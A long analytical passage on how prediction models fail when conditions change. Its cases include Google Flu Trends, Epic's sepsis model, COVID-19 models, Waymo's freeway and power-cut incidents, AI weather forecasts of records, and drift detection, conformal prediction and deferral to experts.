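Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that needs no fitting and predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the last share the CDC published. From March 2007 to August 2015, when Google closed the service, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google's model.

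That comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it would have at the time, because Katsikopoulos and colleagues used final CDC figures, which the agency had revised as late reports arrived. With first-release figures, the error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for the model. A regression on the same single number did a little better than the rule, at 0.24. Not every simple method did well, and a rule that copied the figure from the same week of the previous year had an error of 0.73.

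*Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (Castle, 2021) attributes this to how quickly the rule adapts. Suppose the share of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. A model fitted around the old level will miss by about three percentage points every week until somebody refits it, whereas the rule misses once. But Castle also points out that the rule can't forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, it predicts half the true number every time.

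Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the test covered only one kind of series, gave no probabilities and left out standard epidemic models. They prefer combining several forecasts. Katsikopoulos and colleagues answered part of this in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) by testing a second rule, which assumes the latest trend will continue. Its average error was only slightly smaller, and its percentage error was larger.

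The reply also cites a comparison from Austria, where a rule based on the previous week's trend predicted COVID-19 cases more accurately than the expert team advising the government. Those advisers were using epidemic models, so the result is weak evidence about unaided judgment, and the flu comparison included no human forecasts. For flu, then, the evidence supports using a simpler rule, or combining it with the search data, but not relying on an epidemiologist's judgment instead.

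### Epic's sepsis model was weak before the pandemic

Epic's sepsis model was already performing poorly before the pandemic and the surge of alerts in spring 2020. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside validation using 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

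The validation also compared the alerts with what doctors were already doing. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. For the rest, either the model had missed the sepsis or doctors had treated it promptly.

Epic released the model in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals used it, but the first large independent test wasn't published until about three years later. Any of those hospitals could have run the model for a few months without showing clinicians its scores, then compared the scores with its own patients' records. The model's weakness at Michigan probably came more from differences between hospitals than from changes over time.

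AUCs in other outside tests ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 (quite good), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread comes from differences between the hospitals, and some from how researchers define sepsis and when they stop counting predictions.

Sepsis has no single laboratory test. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, as researchers usually apply them to electronic records, a patient must have failing organs and a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so the ground truth depends partly on what doctors do. If nobody recognizes or treats a patient's sepsis, the patient doesn't count as a case, and missing it isn't recorded as an error for either the model or the doctors.

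Early treatment can also make the model look better than it is. The original version used antibiotics as an input, so the score could rise when a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, before the patient met the full criteria. A validation would then count the doctor's suspicion as the model's prediction. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. The last figure is barely better than chance (0.5), so the model added little to what doctors already suspected.

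In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
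| AUC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC counting only predictions before doctors first acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score above which version 2 catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 had a higher AUC everywhere. Version 2's AUC also fell much less when the comparison included only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. So a better model, fitted to local data, solved much of the problem without handing the predictions over to experts. Even so, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

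Version 2 can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria before it could score them. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of all cases. The third row of the table shows that a threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Local testing matters because a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

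When the model was right, it typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the hospital. The alerts were live, so some of those orders may have been responses to them, and the lead times don't quite compare the model with doctors working independently.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

An alert that works changes what happens to the patient. In a randomized trial that Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues published in 2022, staff in an emergency department saw an automated sepsis warning for only some of the patients who triggered it. Patients whose warnings were visible received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest.

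Preventing sepsis by acting on a model's alerts is good for patients but makes the model's accuracy hard to measure. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis if nobody saw the alerts. If the alerts lead to early antibiotics that prevent five of those cases, only 15 flagged patients develop sepsis, and the model appears to have raised 85 false alarms instead of 80.

Alerts can also increase the number of recorded sepsis cases. Suppose ten of the flagged patients have failing organs for some other reason, and the alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics just in case. All ten now meet the criteria for sepsis. If the alerts prevent no cases, the model's apparent successes rise from 20 to 30. If they also prevent five cases, the total is 25, even though the model's scores are the same in all of these situations.

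Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for the second effect by testing whether recorded sepsis had become more common after version 2 arrived. It hadn't, which is reassuring but not decisive, because prevented cases could have offset added ones in the total. The hospitals had also already been using the original version's alerts, so the earlier rates don't show what doctors would have recorded without any alerts. The surest way to find out is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients, as the trial did, but hospitals that depend on an alert are understandably reluctant to switch it off.

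Experts' predictions have the same problem. In 2001, Becker and colleagues reported that doctors often withdrew life support from patients with a brain haemorrhage because they expected a poor outcome, and that some patients in the supposedly hopeless categories did reasonably well with aggressive treatment. A model fitted to the resulting records would underestimate patients' chances as much as the doctors did, so neither could be used to correct the other.

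### COVID-19 models

During the pandemic, medical researchers built hundreds of models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how ill a patient would become. Wynants and colleagues tracked them in a running review in the *BMJ*. The final version covers 606 new prognostic models and tests of existing ones, of which they rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common fault, in 408 of them, was too small a sample.

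Most of these models never reached a hospital. They failed because their builders had few patients and were in a hurry, not because conditions changed after deployment. In the better studies, AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for new models and from 0.56 to 0.78 for existing models that researchers tested on other patients.

Models that read chest scans did even worse. In 2021, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues examined 62 papers that had passed a basic quality check and found no model fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their images of ordinary pneumonia from scans of children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can score very well on such data by telling adults from children. A radiologist looking through the images would probably have noticed the age difference within minutes. Checking the data this way takes far less of a radiologist's time than diagnosing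 every patient, and it happens before the model makes any predictions.

In 2020, Gupta and colleagues tested 22 published models on 411 adults admitted to a London hospital. None was consistently more useful than blood oxygen alone for predicting deterioration, or than age alone for predicting death. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the arithmetic of fitted weights.

Wynants and colleagues do name several models that performed adequately in sound studies, including QCovid, whose developers fitted it to the records of about six million English adults. In February 2021, the health service in England used QCovid to identify about 1.7 million more people who might be at high risk, and gave those not yet vaccinated priority for a vaccine. With that many records, the developers had enough deaths to learn from within a few months, even though the disease was new.

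An older model also performed better than one might expect. Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns when a hospital patient is getting worse, predates the pandemic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists an AUC of 0.79 for it in a study of COVID-19 patients, matching its pooled AUC across all the studies. According to the review, this result calls for caution because restricting a study to COVID-19 patients can bias the result and because the AUC does not measure calibration. Perhaps the signs that a patient is getting worse, such as rapid breathing and falling oxygen, are much the same whatever the cause.

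Accurate models also became inaccurate as treatment improved. In June 2020, the RECOVERY trial found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. A model that had correctly given such patients a 41% risk of death in April would overstate their risk by 12 percentage points once hospitals adopted the drug, even though the patients looked the same on arrival. A doctor who had read the trial would know this before the hospital had collected any new outcomes, and could sensibly lower the model's predictions for these patients by about three-tenths.

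### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

A driverless car continuously predicts things such as whether the lane ahead is safe to enter. A freeway lane is safe on most nights, but not when a road crew has closed it. The closure is a little like Meehl's broken leg, except that anyone who can see the signs and cones can tell the lane is closed.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, some of them past ramp-closure signs. The company paused freeway rides, filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed the rides later in the year, but the problem recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November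 6 and three more on November 9, about one every four days.

Two episodes in early November attracted the most attention. Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a department spokesman calls Waymo's operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers are present in closure zones, and says earlier restrictions and corrections had not stopped the incidents.

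Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every city that had them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes, and by the end of November it still had no permanent fix.

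Monitoring found this failure promptly, in May, but the first correction didn't solve it. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into cars that passed stopped buses, mostly after Waymo had sent out an update meant to prevent it. Noticing a failure quickly is of limited use if nobody tests the repair under the conditions that caused the failure.

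Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but the crash figures leave out the eleven incidents in closed lanes, because none caused a collision or an injury. Waymo's crash record could therefore improve while the risk to road workers grew.

The incidents also don't show that people do better. Human drivers enter work zones by mistake too, and a fair comparison would need to count how often they do so per mile on the same freeways. Most drivers understand a row of cones or a police car weaving across the lanes, so they probably handle closures better. The regulator didn't need to settle the question, because it could require the cars to stay away.

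Waymo is abstaining on freeways and deferring to people in its test cars, where trained specialists still sit behind the wheel. Passengers now travel by city streets, which usually have more crashes per mile than freeways, and that could offset some of the benefit of abstaining.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes defer to a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

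Waymo itself confirms the reports that requests piled up. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately could not easily do that.

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the step had worked in smaller power cuts. Since then, the fleet had grown, and a single event had made thousands of crossings unusual at once. Each request was sensible on its own, but a car waiting in a junction for an answer is a hazard, and the human reviewers could not answer all the requests in time.

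Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would need to request human confirmation less often. This makes sense if the cars were usually right about dark traffic signals, as 7,000 crossings suggest, because confirmation then adds little safety and much delay. But the company has an interest in describing the problem as excessive caution, and its account doesn't establish how often human reviewers prevented a car from making a mistake.

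## Controlled tests of models on unfamiliar data

In a controlled test, researchers create the unfamiliar conditions themselves, so they can plan a comparison that is usually missing when a deployed model fails. They fit a model to data from some hospitals, regions, years or kinds of event and hold out others. They then score it on new cases of the familiar kind and on the held-out cases, and the difference between the scores is the loss from the shift. Because they already have the outcomes, they can also check whether users could have anticipated the errors from the model's own uncertainty estimates.

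### How much accuracy models lose

For tabular data, researchers often take such splits from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark that is older than most of today's pre-trained models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) used three TableShift datasets to test nine of these models, including four versions of TabPFN. The tasks were to predict voter turnout in the American South from other regions' records, high blood lead levels in children split by household poverty, and loan repayment after the share of borrowers who repay had changed. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the smallest losses on voter turnout and the largest on blood lead.

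The loan results are imprecise because the familiar test set had only 278 borrowers. At that size, an AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the drops in AUC. Models that did better on familiar cases also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones, but no model was especially resistant to shift.

A small average drop in accuracy can hide large differences between places and groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN within and across Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Accuracy averaged 79.6% within a state and 78.2% across states. But the Arizona model was five percentage points less accurate in Massachusetts than the local model, while the Massachusetts model was two points more accurate in Michigan than the local model. Within a state, accuracy for the worst-served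 group averaged 66.8%, which was 12.8 points below the overall average and a much larger gap than the average 1.4-point drop between states.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of 14 shifts and found changes ranging from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 83.5, with a median loss of about six. The median depends on the choice of shifts, so it doesn't predict how much a particular hospital will lose. The study also tested a version of TabPFN that its developers had retrained to expect drift. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and accuracy got worse on three datasets.

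Dividing a loss between covariate and concept shift requires outcomes from both populations. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients without a fever and 30% of those with one. The share with a fever then rises from 20% to 50%, and the error rate among them rises to 40%. The overall error rate rises from 14% to 25%, a loss of 11 points. Changing only the mix of patients would have raised it to 20%, so covariate shift would account for six points and concept shift for five. But changing only the error rate among patients with a fever would have raised it to 16%, so covariate shift would account for nine points and concept shift for two. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses a method called DISDE, which avoids this ambiguity by measuring concept shift on the kinds of cases that both populations share.

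The mix of covariate and concept shift varies even among closely related tasks. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight tasks of filling in sales order fields, such as payment terms, around the time of COVID-19. It classifies the shift as mainly covariate in four tasks and as a mixture of covariate and concept shift in the other four.

### Warnings before the outcomes arrive

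A hospital would like to detect a loss of accuracy before it has any new outcomes. The simplest warning signal is the model's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any answer. Falling confidence suggests a problem, but a model can also become more confident as cases become less familiar. Suppose a regression gives patients with a normal temperature a 50% risk and adds 1 to the log-odds for each degree of fever. The predicted risk is then 73% at one degree of fever and 98% at four, even if no patient in the training data had more than two degrees.

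Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested this with three models that outline brain tumours on scans. When the researchers severely distorted the scans' brightness or blurred them, a single model's confidence barely changed, but disagreement among the three rose by 23% and 31% respectively. The distortions were artificial and reduced accuracy only slightly, so the test doesn't show how the signal would perform after a large real change.

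Ensembles are much worse at detecting a changed relation between input and outcome than at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), which studies networks that predict the result of an action, explains that the members learn from the same data with the same architecture. Their predictions differ where data are thin, but nothing makes them differ when familiar inputs start to lead to different results. If every member has learned to predict sepsis from fever, they will all keep predicting it after fever stops being a sign of sepsis.

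Out-of-distribution scores measure how far a case lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, takes account of how measurements vary together:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new case, μ the average of the old cases and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose pulse and breathing rate have a correlation of 0.9. A patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient with a pulse two standard deviations above average and a breathing rate two below has a distance of 8.9, although neither measurement is unusual by itself. A simpler score is the distance to the nearest old cases.

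Statistical tests for drift compare whole groups of cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the shares of old and new cases that fall below the same value on one measurement. Maximum mean discrepancy checks whether new cases resemble one another more than they resemble old ones. With enough data, such tests can detect changes too small to matter. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level with 100 cases in each group, but with 10,000 in each, a gap of 0.02 is enough. In two of the sales-order tasks, half of the measurements had shifted significantly, but accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points in one task and 11.9 in the other.

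Nguyen and colleagues compared 15 signals with a new one based on retraining. They briefly retrain the last part of a model to get some familiar cases right while contradicting its original predictions for a new batch. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the familiar ones, which keeps the error on the familiar cases high. An unusually low error therefore flags the new batch as different. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) had earlier used disagreement between predictions in a similar way.

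Each batch had 128 cases, and the researchers set each alarm to go off for about 5% of familiar batches. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages their results over seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. It has separate rows for forced disagreement in TabPFN and in TabICL, another pre-trained model for tabular data.

| Signal | Alarms under harmful shifts | Alarms under harmless shifts |
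|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |
| Distance to the nearest old cases | 86% | 86% |
| Drift test (MMD) | 94% | 83% |
| Forced disagreement, TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Forced disagreement, TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The distance scores and the drift test raised alarms under almost any change. In the dataset where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, both of them and stated confidence raised an alarm for every batch. Forced disagreement did best in TabICL, but its lead over stated confidence, which needs no extra computation, was modest. Nguyen and colleagues also used some of the shifted data to choose a setting for their method, although they report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

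If one shift in five were harmful, then at the rates in the table, only 30% of the alarms from stated confidence and 36% of those from forced disagreement in TabICL would be about harmful shifts. The threshold for harm is also debatable, because a hospital might well care about the 4.5-point loss that the researchers counted as harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts. They also exclude concept shift, which charts alone can't reveal, as the example of the two worlds showed. With confirmed outcomes for the same 128 cases, one could estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about seven points, whatever the kind of shift.

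An uncertainty signal may also be of little use for deferral even when it still identifies errors. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images until the overlap between a model's outline and the correct one fell from 0.764 to 0.186, where 1 is perfect. The AUC for finding wrong pixels from the model's uncertainty fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. But deferring the most uncertain pixels didn't help much, because most of the remaining pixels were wrong too.

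### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set will miss the right one. It works with any model. For example, a hospital could apply it to a model that divides its probability among three diagnoses, using 19 patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data did not go into fitting the model.

1. For each of the 19, the hospital computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
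2. It sorts the scores and picks a cut-off. For a miss rate of at most α with n cases, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a 95% set, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the cut-off is the largest score.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a score no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80, it keeps those with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with a 70% chance of flu, 25% of COVID-19 and 5% of bacterial pneumonia gets the set "flu or COVID-19".

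The guarantee assumes that the old and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that the 20 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The set can miss only if the new patient has the highest score, and under this assumption the chance of that is at most one in 20.

By the same reasoning, a method with n calibration cases can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless its prediction set includes every possible answer. A hospital with 12 calibration patients, for example, can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/13, or about 7.7%. A useful set needs at least 19 patients to guarantee 95% coverage and at least 99 to guarantee 99%.

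Even with 19 patients, the 5% is an average over all the groups of 19 the hospital might have had. The chance that the hospital's cut-off covers fewer than 90% of future patients can be as high as 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. The guarantee is also an average over patients. If 50 of the next 1,000 have a new disease, the sets could miss all 50 and still reach 95% overall.

The guarantee can fail under distribution shift. In the example of the two worlds, the model was always right and certain on the old records, so every score is 0 and so is the cut-off. If the relation then reverses, every set contains a single, wrong diagnosis, and the miss rate is 100% instead of the promised 5%. If only the mix of patients has changed, statisticians can correct the cut-off by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. After a concept shift, the hospital needs new outcomes, though 19 are enough to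 set a new cut-off.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather can be forecast from explicit theory as well as by fitted models and experts. Physics-based models calculate future weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, while most AI weather models learn from several decades of past weather. A record high temperature is above any in an AI model's training data for that place and time of year, but the equations should still apply.

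Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several AI models with HRES, the main high-resolution model of the European weather centre ECMWF. They defined records separately for each place and month using data from 1979 to 2017, which gave 162,751 heat records in 2020, many of them from the same heatwaves. Most of the AI models predicted ordinary temperatures better than HRES, but HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were capped near the old maximum.

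Part of this advantage comes from scoring forecasts only when a record occurred. A forecaster who predicted record heat every day would never miss a record, and this scoring would ignore the false alarms. HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares an author with theirs, found that the ranking depends on which score is used. For every 100 heat records that occurred in 2022, its results work out as follows.

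| Model | Records it predicted | Records it missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught about twice as many records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. On these figures, HRES is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. Most of the difference was in calibration, which a forecaster can correct with enough past cases. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated the forecasts before comparing them and found the AI models more informative in most settings.

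These AI models also give a single forecast that is close to an average of the possibilities. Suppose temperatures of 34°C and 40°C are equally likely and the record is 38°C. The average is 37°C, which would not break the record, even though there is a 50% chance that the actual temperature will. A single run of a physics model would show something like 34°C or 40°C.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing ensembles, which in weather forecasting are sets of possible futures. It tested two probabilistic AI systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. Three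 days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than the physics ensemble's.

The ground truth is uncertain even for temperature. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the AI systems against the reconstruction that had supplied some of their training data, the AI systems clearly won, but the results were mixed against the other. The AI systems won again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by a smaller margin of 7% to 10% for forecasts three days ahead.

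### Storms stronger than any in the training data

An AI model that predicts a record local event may have trained on equally strong events elsewhere, so its success doesn't necessarily mean it can predict events stronger than any it has seen. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training versions of the AI model FourCastNet on data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest kinds, and then giving them Category 5 storms. The models forecast ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, but couldn't forecast those storms. A model trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin could still forecast Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

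A later study by some of the same researchers, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), examines the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The area around the city received an average of 60 millimetres in 12 hours, nearly twice the maximum of 33 in the training data for that area. GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. To find out how, the researchers retrained GraphCast with rainfall in similar storms elsewhere capped at 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30, even though the local training data were unchanged and it still predicted the storm's winds and pressure well.

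GraphCast had therefore relied on heavy rain in other places. This helps in regions with short weather records, but not with a storm that would be unprecedented everywhere. GraphCast also underpredicted very rare events that had precedents. For five storms outside the tropics that each brought more than 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. Sun and colleagues attribute some of this to the way such models blur small features, which is unrelated to a lack of precedents.

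However, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that StormGen, a system that generates artificial storms, produced storms like the most severe ones even after its developers had withheld those from training. Producing a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting when and where one will happen, but the result suggests that learned models can sometimes go beyond their data.

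AI models have also become very good at forecasting cyclones in general. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), an AI system called FGN predicted locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 for which a comparison was possible, but it still underestimated peak winds. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) largely fixed that weakness by also training on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Their system's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the physics ensemble, and it predicted wind speeds better than a specialized American physics model.

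So some of the earlier failures came from training data that understated the wind in cyclones, rather than from an inability to go beyond precedent. The new system's developers kept the strongest storms in its training data, so its success doesn't show that it could forecast a storm stronger than any on record. Real storms like that are too rare for a good test. All the Category 5 data in the 2025 evaluation in *AIFS-TC* (2026) came from two storms.

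### Theory as an alternative to the expert

These tests support using an explicit theory when there are no similar past cases, and correcting it with whatever past data exist. HRES had no obvious cap at the old records, and it is the better model for someone who mainly wants to avoid missing new ones. But more than a third of heat records were above every forecast in the physics ensemble, because its forecasts were too similar to one another. Wessel and colleagues added a standard statistical correction fitted to two earlier years, and that share fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI systems. The AI systems still had better Brier scores.

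Few fields have a theory as good as the physics of the atmosphere. Drug dosing comes close, but nobody has comparable equations for sepsis, elections or hiring. Where such equations exist, forecasters can refer an unprecedented case from a statistical model to one based on the equations, instead of to a person, and can check both models against the same outcomes.

Very few of the controlled tests include a person. Most compare models with other models, so they show when a model gets worse but not whether an expert would have done better. Wessel and colleagues point out that their comparison leaves out the judgment of the meteorologists who turn model output into public forecasts.

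Hurricane forecasting provides one of the rare comparisons between models and experts. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) tested learned models of storm intensity on data from 2002 to 2023. The official forecast from the US National Hurricane Center was more accurate than the study's model, even though the model's input included the forecasters' written discussions, which sometimes state the official forecast. But those forecasters also consult physics-based and statistical models, so their success isn't evidence for unaided judgment. The study didn't focus on unprecedented storms, and it didn't include the system that Alet and colleagues built and offer to human forecasters as guidance.

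## Signals for handing a case to an expert

Warning signals can add errors as well as prevent them, because each false alarm takes a familiar case away from a model that usually gets it right. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a new disease. The model misdiagnoses 10% of the familiar cases and 50% of the new ones, while the doctors misdiagnose 20% and 30%. If the model handles everyone, it makes 98 + 10 = 108 errors. An alarm that catches 80% of the new cases and goes off by mistake for 10% of the rest sends 114 patients to the doctors, and the total rises to about 115 errors.

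| Patients handed over | Number | Errors if the model decides | Errors if the doctors decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 16 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Familiar | 98 | 9.8 | 19.6 |

The doctors avoid 3.2 errors and add 9.8, so the total rises to 114.6. Even if the alarm caught all 20 novel patients, the doctors would avoid only four errors, which is still fewer than they add. Handing over cases reduces total errors only if the false-alarm rate is below about 3.3%. At that rate, a third of the patients handed over are novel, compared with 14% with the looser alarm.

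The same alarm becomes useful if the disease spreads. With 100 novel patients in every 1,000, the doctors avoid 16 errors and add nine. The errors avoided and added are equal when about 6% of patients are novel. The alarm is also worth having if a mistake about a novel patient is more than about three times as harmful as a mistake about a familiar one.

A quick human check can make an alarm with many false positives usable. Suppose a nurse looks at the 114 flagged charts, sends 90% of the novel patients to the doctors and returns 80% of the familiar ones to the model. The doctors then see about 14 novel patients and 20 familiar ones, and total errors fall to about 107.

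### Signals from outcomes and from people

The automatic warning signals compared in the controlled tests use only the inputs and the model's output, so they can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Recent outcomes can reveal such a change, and so can people who know about it.

The simplest signal to check is the number of comparable cases on record, which a hospital can count before it makes any prediction. A database of 40,000 patients may contain only six pregnant women with a particular complication, and a count that low is a sign that any fitted estimate for the seventh will be unstable. A high count is much less informative, because earlier patients who looked the same may have had a different disease.

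The number of similar cases the expert has seen also matters. A doctor who trained in a unit that treated 200 such women is a much better person to ask than one who has seen only the same six.

Worsening calibration can reveal a changed relation between predictors and outcome that a count of cases would miss, but detecting it takes time. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, but their true risk has doubled to 20%. If the hospital investigates whenever 16 or more of 100 such patients have the outcome, it will notice the change 87% of the time. When nothing has changed, it will investigate needlessly 4% of the time. With ten such patients a week and an outcome that takes 30 days to confirm, the hospital needs about 14 weeks to collect the results. If it runs this test on 12 separate groups and none has changed, the chance of at least one needless investigation rises to 39%.

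Checking overall calibration is also a poor way to detect a problem that affects few people. In the opening example, the 20 novel patients raise the model's errors from an expected 100 to 108, while chance alone typically moves the total by nine or ten. The hospital has to track unusual patients separately, which it can do only after somebody notices that they are unusual. A clear decline in calibration is a reason to recalibrate or refit the model, but it is a reason to defer to the doctors only if they do better on the same patients.

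Late outcomes can make both checks misleading. Suppose 100 patients with a new infection enter hospital on the same day, and 20 of them will eventually die. Ten days later, 12 have died, 28 have gone home and 60 are still in bed. The death rate is then 30% among patients whose outcome is known and 12% among all 100. A model that correctly predicted 20% looks wrong against either figure, and a doctor who remembers the deaths may also overestimate the death rate.

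An authority's announcement of a new definition gives advance warning, but data revisions are usually discovered only when somebody compares the first published figures with the final ones. Neither a new definition nor a revision shows whether the model or the expert is better, because both have been learning from a record that is now in doubt. It is usually sensible to wait for final outcomes or relabel old ones, and to rely less on recent scores until then.

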